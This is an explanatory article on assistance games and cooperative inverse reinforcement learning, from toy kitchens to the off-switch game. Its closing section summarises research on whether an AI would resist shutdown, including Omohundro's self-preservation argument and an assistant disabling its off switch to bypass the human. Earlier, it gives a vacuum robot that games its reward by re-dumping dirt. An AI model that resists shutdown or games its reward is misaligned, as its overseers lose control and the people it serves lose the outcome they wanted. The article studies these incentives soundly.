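# Assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: from small demonstrations to language-model agents

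## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping. Its two players, a human and a machine assistant, act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human knows what earns the reward, so the assistant has to work it out from the human's actions and be useful in the meantime. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to study how a machine could serve a person's goals when nobody has managed to write them down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

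### Machines with the wrong objective

Many AI methods start from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the machine might do. The designer supplies the rule, and the machine searches for the policy (a way of choosing an action in every situation) that earns the highest total. If the rule leaves something out, a better search makes matters worse. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with this warning and add an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. If a designer who wants a clean floor rewards a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

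Instead of writing the reward function down, a designer can infer it from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by finding a reward function that would explain the behaviour, which is the reverse of planning, where the reward function is given and the algorithm looks for behaviour that scores well on it. To make the inference, IRL assumes that people act optimally for their own reward, or nearly so. Near-optimal behaviour is often modelled as Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, at a rate β. A person acts at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best action when β is very large. Even with this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so an algorithm needs a further rule, or a prior probability for each candidate, to choose among them.

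One way to apply IRL to Wiener's problem is to have a machine watch a human, infer the human's reward function, and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in this plan. The first is that the machine would adopt the person's reward function as its own, so a robot that inferred a desire for coffee from someone's morning behaviour would try to get coffee for itself. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell extended the example to a whole morning routine. A robot that naively optimises what it infers from the routine will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, whereas a useful robot makes the coffee while the person is washing. The designer can easily fix this flaw by defining the machine's objective as reward for the human and having the machine learn what that reward is.

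The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is doing the task well, which is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee in front of a passive observer never shows where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. A person who wanted to teach would explain these things along with the steps. The learner might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee under guidance and get it wrong. Standard IRL cannot represent any of this, because it treats the person's behaviour as if they did not know anyone was watching.

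### The game, element by element

CIRL addresses both flaws by making the human and the assistant players in one game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates every part of this game with a toy kitchen called ChefWorld. A human wants to cook a meal with the help of a robotic arm but, by assumption, cannot or will not say which meal. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Either player can chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée tomatoes or toast bread.

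The formal definition lists the following elements. The probabilities and the discount in the right-hand column are for illustration.

| Element | Symbol | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | The condition of each ingredient: spinach absent or chopped; tomatoes absent, chopped or puréed; bread absent, sliced or toasted |
| The human's actions | Aᴴ | Chop, slice or wait |
| The assistant's actions | Aᴬ | Chop, slice or wait, and also purée or toast |
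| Transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴬ) | Toasting sliced bread yields toast, always or (with a clumsy gripper) nine times in ten |
| Reward parameters, which only the human sees | θ, from a set Θ | Soup or salad |
| Shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) | Both players score 1 when the intended dish is ready, and 0 until then |
| Prior: the starting probabilities of states and reward parameters | P₀(s₀, θ) | An empty counter, with soup and salad equally likely |
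| Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | γ | At γ = 0.9, a dinner five turns away counts for 0.59 of a dinner now |

Play begins with a random draw of the initial state and of θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees which θ came up. At every step both players see the current state and choose an action, both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and the transition rule produces the next state. A pair of policies, πᴴ for the human and πᴬ for the assistant, therefore has a single score, the expected discounted sum of the rewards:

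J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

An optimal pair is one that makes J as large as possible.

In the 2016 definition, the assistant receives rewards but does not observe them, since its policy takes only past states and actions as input. If it could observe the rewards, it could often infer θ from them. Some later versions relax this restriction. The reward parameters can also be richer than a choice between two dishes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task in which θ is the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

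The players share one reward function, so they have no conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has their own desires. In the game, the assistant goes wrong only because of what it does not know. This simplifies the problem considerably by assuming that engineers who knew the right reward function could get a machine to pursue it. In return, the model needs no separate bonus for teaching or learning, because a human who informs the assistant gets better help and an assistant that learns earns more reward.

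### Belief and best response

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the reward parameters θ. After each human action, the assistant updates this belief using Bayes' rule. The new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that a human with that θ would have taken that action. The assistant calculates this chance from the human model, which is its assumption about how a person with given goals behaves.

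Suppose the assistant in the kitchen initially assigns probability 0.5 each to soup and salad. It assumes that the cook picks at random among the jobs her dish still needs from her, and waits only when none is left. A cook making soup would then start with the tomatoes or the bread, each with probability 1/2, while a cook making salad would start with the tomatoes, the bread or the spinach, each with probability 1/3. When the cook chops the tomatoes, the probability of soup rises from 0.5 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. She then slices the bread. A soup cook would do this next with certainty and a salad cook with probability 1/2, so the probability of soup rises to 0.75. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but soup becomes more likely because a salad cook might have chopped the spinach instead.

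The assistant would have reached a different answer with a different model of the human. If it had assumed that salad cooks always begin with the spinach, the first chopped tomato would have raised the probability of soup to 1. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify a distinctive feature of assistance games in this: the change in belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

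A best response is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. Suppose the assistant has only stood by so far and believes with probability 0.75 that the cook is making soup. If it purées the tomatoes now, it will ruin a salad one time in four. If it toasts the bread, it makes progress on either dish. Meanwhile, a cook making salad will chop the spinach, and a cook making soup will wait because there is nothing left to chop, so the assistant can tell which meal to finish. Toasting first succeeds every time and takes no longer than puréeing first, so the best response starts with the toast. The assistant hedges and gathers information here because doing so raises the expected reward, not because anyone programmed it to do either.

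Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a game in which the human first demonstrates and the assistant later acts alone. If the human demonstrates as though no assistant existed, a best response for the assistant is to infer θ by IRL and then maximise reward for the average θ under its belief. Whether the human should demonstrate this way is a separate question that cannot be stated within IRL.

### From two players to one

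The best response in the kitchen was a plan for one decision-maker who cannot see everything, and a standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and its single agent always sees the current state. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the agent must choose actions using a belief about the hidden part, based on its observations.

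Holding the human's policy fixed turns an assistance game into a POMDP for the assistant. The full state becomes the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees s and never θ. The human stops being a player, and her behaviour becomes part of how the world moves. If she takes action aᴴ with probability πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the chance of reaching state s′ after the assistant's action is

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴬ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ),

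where the sum runs over her possible actions. The expected reward is an average of the same kind, and her action becomes an observation from which the assistant can learn about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The two-recipe kitchen has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 conditions of the food and two values of θ, hence 36 full states. That is a tiny problem. POMDPs in general are very hard to compute.

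Fixing the human's policy is one way to reduce the game to a one-player problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game can also be reduced when both policies are still open. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see and tells the human what to do for each possible θ and the assistant what to do next. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP over pairs of s and θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, so the assistant can discard the history of play once it has updated that belief. This construction assumes perfect agreement between the players before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both sides when real people are involved.

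### Where the idea came from

The one-player form is the older of the two. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, defined a hidden-goal MDP in which an assistant watches a person act and takes turns with them, without seeing their goal. Their examples include a cook with a set of possible dishes, a smart home that opens doors and switches on appliances, and a computer user looking for a folder. In an earlier conference paper of the same title, Fern and colleagues described the task as an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. One can picture the model as a set of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which.

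CIRL also has a hidden goal, visible actions, and a reward counted from the person's point of view, but its formal definition treats the person's policy differently. A hidden-goal MDP includes that policy, π, as a given, and Fern and colleagues allow it to be arbitrarily far from optimal. The assistant may have to estimate π, and they provide a quick method for doing so that starts by assuming the person is close to rational. The CIRL definition omits π and leaves the human to choose a policy, aiming for the same reward as the assistant.

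This gives the human a reason to teach. In a hidden-goal model with the probabilities used above, a cook who wants salad starts with the spinach one time in three, because the model assigns that behavior to such cooks. In CIRL, she can see that starting with the spinach, unlike the other two jobs, will immediately reveal her goal to the assistant, so she has good reason to start there. She may even choose a slightly worse action now if it gives the assistant information that leads to better help later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL in what it can represent, and say the key difference is how it treats the human.

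The older form is still used in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues name both papers as the origin of assistance games, and they train their assistant against a fixed model of the human, so their computational problem has the same form as Fern and colleagues'. Because the simulated person does not adjust as the assistant changes, any teaching by the human has to be built into the human model.

"Assistance game" now refers to a family of models. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL was meant as the simplest base case, an MDP with one extra player and one hidden quantity, and that the off-switch game, in which a human can shut the assistant down, is an instance of CIRL. Other assistance games drop some of CIRL's assumptions. In CIRL both players see the full state, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives each player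 separate and possibly incomplete observations, so the assistant may know things that the human does not. CIRL also keeps θ constant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference can change between rounds and the assistant, unlike in CIRL, sees the reward after each round.

### The same parts in RLHF

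Developers usually train general AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gives the human and the machine different roles than an assistance game does. RLHF begins with a language model that can already write. People rate its answers or choose between two. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

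Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish RLHF from assistance games by where the human is. In RLHF, the human is outside the environment and provides feedback, and a user's messages are part of the state the assistant responds to. In an assistance game, the human is a second agent inside the environment, and the score depends on reward parameters that only this agent knows at the start. If the kitchen arm were trained by RLHF, people would compare pairs of its moves and mark the better one, and the arm would learn to make moves that such people tend to approve of. In the assistance game, the arm scores if this particular cook ends up with the dish she had in mind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues would describe her chopping as both earning reward and signalling the hidden state.

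RLHF and assistance games also differ in how much behaviour they evaluate at once. Laidlaw and colleagues describe RLHF for language models as comparing conversations that are identical up to the assistant's last message, so each judgement concerns a single reply. In an assistance game, the return J adds up reward over the whole interaction, so a move that achieves nothing by itself, such as asking a question, can still raise J.

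Emmons and colleagues remark that RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games, so the two are not strict alternatives. On that reading, a rating is one kind of action the human can take, and the reward model is the assistant's estimate of θ. That estimate is fixed when training ends and stays the same for every later user.

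## What did the first small experiments find?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that ignoring teaching, as IRL does, can reduce reward. They constructed a game in which a human who does her own part as well as possible ends up with less reward than one who does it slightly worse. The game has only two moves, and school algebra is enough to solve it.

### Paperclips and staples

A human and an assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where the reward parameter θ is between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.8, she values a paperclip four times as much as a staple. The assistant initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant sees her choice and then works alone, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Both players receive the same score, which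 is the total value of everything they have made.

Suppose the human behaves like the expert in IRL and makes what she values most. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

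A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If the assistant responds as above, her three options have the following results.

| She makes | The assistant then makes | Value of her items | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

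An expert would make two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. If the human makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.10 on the assistant's.

The same comparison shows how close to indifferent she has to be before this pays. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, which is worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal when

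92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 1 − 51/92 = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

On the paperclip side, the matching threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. Anywhere between these two values, the human should make one of each.

Once she does so, the assistant has to interpret her choices differently. If she chooses one of each, it can now infer that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The average of that range is still 0.5, so 50 of each remains the assistant's best response. If she chooses two staples, it can infer that θ is below 41/92, which makes 90 staples an even safer choice than before. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair of policies as the optimal equilibrium, which does not include the expert demonstration.

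The average gain from teaching is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the players earn 69 with expert demonstrations and about 69.27 with the teaching policy, and they would earn about 69.28 if the assistant knew θ from the start. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all the reward lost to the assistant's ignorance, but that loss was small because it occurs only with the roughly one human in nine who is close to indifferent. This one game proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it is weak evidence of how much teaching would help elsewhere. The result also led Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to warn that experienced users of a system that learns from demonstrations will probably start shaping their demonstrations to suit it, which will break the assumption on which it learns.

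### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a larger problem by simulating a robot moving around a grid. In the first half of each game, the human steers the robot, starting from the middle of the grid, while the assistant watches. The robot then starts again from a random position with the assistant in control.

The reward at each place on the map depends on a few fixed points, three in some games and ten in others. Each point raises or lowers the reward around it, and the effect fades with distance. θ represents the human's preferences by listing the strength of each point as a number between −1 and 1. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows their strengths.

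The assistant learned by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that applies Boltzmann rationality to whole paths. The method looks for strengths under which a Boltzmann-rational person would, on average, spend as much time near each point as the demonstrator did. Two simulated humans took turns at teaching it. The expert followed the path with the highest reward. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

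φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) records how much the path passes near each point, so the first term is the reward collected along the path. φ_θ is the average record the assistant would expect from a person with these preferences, and the second term penalises a path for differing from it. The weight η sets how much reward the human will give up to show the assistant these preferences. This rule is an approximation, because an exact best response would require solving a POMDP whose state includes the assistant's belief.

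Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a map that has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the assistant learns little except where the reward is highest. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, and the assistant learns the rewards across the map much more accurately. This helps because the assistant starts its half of the game at a random position, where the second-best area may be the only one it can easily reach.

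The experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn values of θ. The main measure was regret, the reward the assistant would have collected had it known θ minus the reward it did collect. Regret was significantly lower after instructive demonstrations, with both three points and ten. Instructive demonstrations also did better on two other measures, which compared the inferred preferences with the true ones. Their advantage on those two measures was larger with three points, probably because three strengths are easier to teach than ten.

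In a follow-up, the researchers varied β, the Boltzmann rationality parameter that sets how rational the assistant assumes the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. If the assistant assumes that the human moves at random, it learns nothing from watching her. If it assumes that she is almost perfectly rational, it expects her to take the single best path, but many landscapes share the same best path, so she can't show which one is hers. When the assistant allows for some error, the time it expects her to spend near a lesser peak depends on that peak's height, so a detour there gives the assistant information about the height.

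All the humans in these experiments were simulated. Unlike most people, the instructive demonstrator knew which learning algorithm it was teaching and could calculate what that algorithm would infer from a demonstration. The results are good evidence that teaching helps when the teacher understands the learner this well, but they do not show that real people would choose such paths. Researchers call a human who acts partly to inform the assistant *pedagogic*, and an assistant that interprets her actions as meant to inform *pragmatic*. In these experiments the instructive demonstrator was pedagogic, but the assistant was not pragmatic, because it still treated the demonstrator as an ordinary, slightly imperfect expert.

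### Agents that learned to watch, follow and ask

In the grid experiment, the researchers wrote the teaching rule themselves. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) tested whether teaching and learning would appear if nobody programmed either. They trained two neural networks together by trial and error. One was the assistant, and the other, the principal, stood in for the human and knew the goal.

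The two agents moved around a five-by-five grid that held ten objects of two classes, one of which was the target. Collecting an object of the target class earned both agents a point, and collecting one of the other class lost them a point. A game lasted ten steps. The agents received no rewards until it was over, so the assistant could not find the target by picking something up and checking the score. It also had no explicit belief or human model, so it had to store anything it inferred from the principal's movements in the network's memory.

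Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents and tested them on 100 layouts that they had not seen in training. These were the average scores:

| Rule | Principal alone | With the assistant | With an assistant that knows the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal moves for free | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Each move by the principal costs 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

When movement carried a high penalty, the principal did very little, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. Sometimes the principal stayed where it was, and the assistant inferred the target from that. When the assistant had no memory, the joint score fell to 4.1 under the first rule, barely above what the principal scored alone, and to 2.0 under the second.

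*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) shows that an agent can communicate by standing still. In a similar game, the informed agent learned to collect the first object if it was good and to stay still otherwise. Either way, the helper could infer which class was good, and it then collected the good objects. The informed agent took about 4 actions per game, compared with 29 when it played alone, and the average reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29 out of an expected maximum of 10. Even when a good object was right next to it, the informed agent waited for the helper to cross the grid and collect the object.

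In another of Woodward and colleagues' experiments, each agent could see only the cells next to it, and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to walk alongside the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the target, then collected objects on its own. It learned to gather information this way from the shared score alone.

The assistant learned to ask a question in a more contrived game. Woodward and colleagues let the assistant see the target in half of the games and gave the principal a small penalty for moving. The principal could not tell whether the assistant already knew the target, so it had less reason to volunteer the information. The grid was a small L-shape containing one object. When the assistant did not know whether to collect the object, it moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then moved until the object came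 into view, and took one more step towards it only if the object was worth collecting. In effect, the assistant's move was a question, and the principal answered by taking or not taking the extra step. But the game had only eight possible tasks, and the agents had trained on all of them, so the experiment does not show that this convention would work in unfamiliar situations.

Finally, Woodward and colleagues replaced the principal with real people. Ten participants unfamiliar with the research each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without, collecting either lemons or plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The assistants had scored 4.6 with the artificial principals used in training. Almost all of this gap came from the 12% of games in which the assistant pursued the wrong fruit. In the other games, people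 and assistants averaged 4.7.

The assistants could work with people well enough, but sometimes misread them. Woodward and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that the two networks had developed habits that worked only with each other. In the game with the restricted view, for example, each pair tended to open with a move in the same direction every time, but the direction varied from pair to pair. An assistant trained with one partner would therefore misread an unfamiliar one, such as a person. The researchers suggest training each assistant with a population of partners. Training was also unreliable in this last experiment, where the agents had to learn from images. Even with the more stable of two methods, 64% of the training runs failed.

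### Half a pie, and then a question

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues studied what a perfect assistant would do, rather than how to build one. Shah also explained the paper's kitchen examples on the podcast TalkRL. In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot answer questions. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. The best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling, and then finish the pie.

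Waiting for Alice is better than guessing if she will arrive soon enough. If the three pies are equally likely to be the right one, and only the right one is worth a point, a guess earns 1/3 of a point on average. A pie made after asking earns 1, so the value of information is 2/3 before counting the delay. If the pie loses a tenth of its remaining value each turn, it is worth about 0.35 after ten turns and 0.31 after eleven. The robot should therefore wait if Alice will arrive within ten turns, and guess otherwise.

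Shah contrasts this robot with a system made of two separate modules, one that infers what the human wants and another that acts on the result. Such a system cannot form the pie plan, because the module that makes the crust would have to depend on an answer Alice has not yet given, and only the other module can ask her. In an assistance game, questions and kitchen work are the same kind of action, so one plan can include both.

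Planning what to learn along with what to do also limits what the assistant asks. A household robot whose only task was to learn its owner's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, since all of these are questions about her preferences. An assistant that is planning its week has no use for the answer about aliens unless an invasion becomes likely, so it can leave the question until then.

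In another of Shah's examples, the assistant learns without asking questions. It starts by loading dirty dishes into the dishwasher, a job that obviously needs doing. Meanwhile it notices that the human is collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. The assistant can help with the pie she is making now, whereas a system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it could watch her bake once and help the next time.

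Shah and colleagues proved that these advantages depend on interleaving learning and acting. If all the communication comes before all the action, the assistance problem becomes equivalent to reward learning. The grid experiment was close to this form because the human gave a demonstration and the assistant then worked alone. It could therefore test whether a human should teach, but not whether an assistant would start on the crust.

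Shah told the podcast that the paper defines the problem mathematically and examines whether an optimal agent would behave as one would like, but not how to obtain such an agent in practice. The examples are good evidence that the assistance game rewards sensible behaviour. A learning algorithm might still fail to find that behaviour, as most of Woodward and colleagues' runs with images did.

### Making sense of vague instructions

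People usually tell an assistant what they want, but often leave out details they expect it to fill in. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that combines what a person says with what she is doing. Unlike the fruit-collecting networks, CLIPS has an explicit model of the human and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

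The model assumes that a person with a goal makes a near-optimal plan for both players, follows her own part of it, and sometimes mentions a few of the coming steps aloud. A language model estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in the words the assistant heard. CLIPS uses both her movements and her words each time it updates its estimate of her goal, then chooses the action with the least expected effort to reach the goal.

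In the update, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count only the human's actions and words as evidence about her plan, even though the plan covers both players. If the assistant also counted its own past moves, then after standing still it would conclude that the human must want something for which she needs no help.

CLIPS was tested in two simulated worlds, with a program playing the human in both. In the first, a gridworld called Doors, Keys & Gems, the human wants one of four gems, and many of the gems are behind locked doors that open with a key of the same colour. This world had 30 problems, each with only one instruction because a second would have made the goal obvious. The second, VirtualHome, simulates a household. It had 25 problems with 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting a table for a certain number of people.

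In one gridworld problem, the human asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem she is heading for, and CLIPS fetches both. In a VirtualHome problem, she puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that she wants three of each. When CLIPS cannot tell which goal is hers, it does something that will be useful whichever goal is right, like the robot that starts with the crust. For example, asked to unlock a red door when there are two, it opens the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem.

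On average, CLIPS assigned a probability of 0.74 to the true gem, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the human's words and 0.31 for one that used only her movements. A perfect score was impossible because the evidence sometimes fitted several gems equally well. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images, scored 0.29 on the same problems, though this result doesn't show what later models can do. In the gridworld, assistants that relied on words alone, movements alone or a literal reading of the instruction took between 26% and 68% longer than CLIPS to reach the goal. In VirtualHome, where there were more possible goals, CLIPS assigned a probability of 0.63 to the true one.

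Real people took part only as judges. One hundred participants in the United States each looked at 15 gridworld problems, chose the gems that the human might want, and said how the robot should help. Their average answers correlated closely with those of CLIPS (0.93 for the goals and 0.96 for the help). This supports the human model as an account of how people interpret such requests. It is weaker evidence about how people make them, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, drawing on conversations they had observed in earlier studies.

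CLIPS cannot ask questions, however unsure it is of the human's goal. To keep the calculation manageable, it evaluates each action as though the goal would become clear immediately afterwards, so it assigns no value to learning more about the goal. During the tests, it also stopped updating its belief after the human gave her last instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list clarifying questions as a future extension, which would need an assistant that plans for how its beliefs might change.

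### Longer lists of goals and less predictable people

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is easy for four gems or twelve household tasks. In less constrained settings, the number of goals grows very quickly. If a person might or might not want each of twenty items on a table, there are more than a million possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal becomes impractical at that scale, and suggest concentrating on the most likely ones. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that researchers had still explored assistance games only in simple settings, and moved to building houses in Minecraft. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", avoids inferring the goal. It gives the assistant extra reward for increasing the human's empowerment, which is roughly her ability to affect what happens next. This doesn't require a list of goals, but the method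 can calculate empowerment exactly only in very simple environments.

The experiments also revealed little about real people. Ten participants collected fruit with an assistant and a hundred judged CLIPS's problems, but nobody had to live with an assistant that misread them or had time to learn how to teach one. In all of these games, the human also knows what she wants from the start. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) removed that condition in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, where an assistant helps a person who chooses repeatedly among options while still finding out which of them she likes. The assistant can misread her choices, because an early one may be an experiment and not a preference.

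The designers also specified the form of the reward in every case. They gave the grid-navigation assistant the locations of the only points on the map that mattered to the human, leaving unknown how much she valued each one. CLIPS assumed that she wanted one of four gems. If she had only wanted to find the way out, Bayes' rule would still have divided all of the probability among the gems, and as she walked towards the exit, the assistant could have assigned more and more probability to the gem nearest the exit.

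## Why would an assistant that is unsure of its goal let itself be switched off?

In the small experiments, the human lost a few points when the assistant misread her. If an assistant could do serious harm, she would want a way to stop it, and an off switch seems the obvious choice. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Researchers disagree about whether a capable machine would allow this. Some argue that it would have no reason to resist unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that no such programming is needed, because a machine usually has to keep running to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

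*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this dispute mathematically. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that when Russell, a co-author, gave talks to AI researchers about existential risk, the possibility of simply turning a system off kept coming up. The paper was partly a reply to that suggestion. Its conclusion matches Omohundro's for machines that take their goal for granted, but it shows that an assistant can have a reason to leave its off switch working if it is unsure how good its plan is and expects the human to use the switch well.

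### Act, stop or wait

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. The assistant is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it, so U corresponds to the reward parameters θ. The assistant moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch, and both players then receive U. It can switch itself off, and both receive 0. Or it can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait. She then either lets the action go ahead, for a reward of U, or switches the assistant off, for a reward of 0.

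The zero is only a reference point, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than having the assistant off. The game is meant to measure the assistant's incentive to bypass oversight, so the assistant needs an option without oversight, though Hadfield-Menell conceded to Filan that it is a little weird for the assistant to choose whether the human can turn it off.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U], because an action that the human stops contributes nothing. The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

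Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A machine that switched itself off at every opportunity would easily meet the requirement of never resisting shutdown, but it would not be useful. Δ is positive only when waiting is better than both switching off and acting without permission.

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to delete a folder that looks like a duplicate. It thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the folder really is a duplicate, in which case deleting it is worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that it is the only copy, in which case deleting it is worth −20. The human knows which it is and will stop the deletion only if it would do harm. The three options have these values:

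- Acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

So Δ = 8 − 4 = 4. This assistant would delete the folder if it could not consult anyone. It waits because there is a one-in-five chance that the human will prevent a loss of 20, and 0.2 × 20 = 4.

### Why the incentive is never negative

The same reasoning works for any belief about U, as long as the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it when U is below 0. Then π(U)U equals max(U, 0), so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)].

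Waiting beats acting by E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)], which is the average loss that the human prevents. It beats switching off by E[max(U, 0)], the average gain from the actions she allows. Δ is the smaller of these two margins:

Δ = min( E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)] )

Neither margin can be negative, so Δ can't be either. If the assistant assigns some probability to U being above 0 and some to U being below 0, both margins are positive, so Δ is positive and waiting is the only best choice. This is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It holds even if the assistant is almost sure that the action is good.

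The size of the incentive depends on how sure the assistant is. In the table, the rewards stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the folder is a duplicate changes.

| Probability of a duplicate | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 0 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
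| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Δ is largest at two-thirds, where the assistant has no preference between acting and switching off, and it falls to zero as the assistant becomes certain either way. At 0.99, waiting is still the best choice, but only by 0.2. The game has no penalty for waiting, and adding a small one for the delay or for using the human's attention would cancel this advantage.

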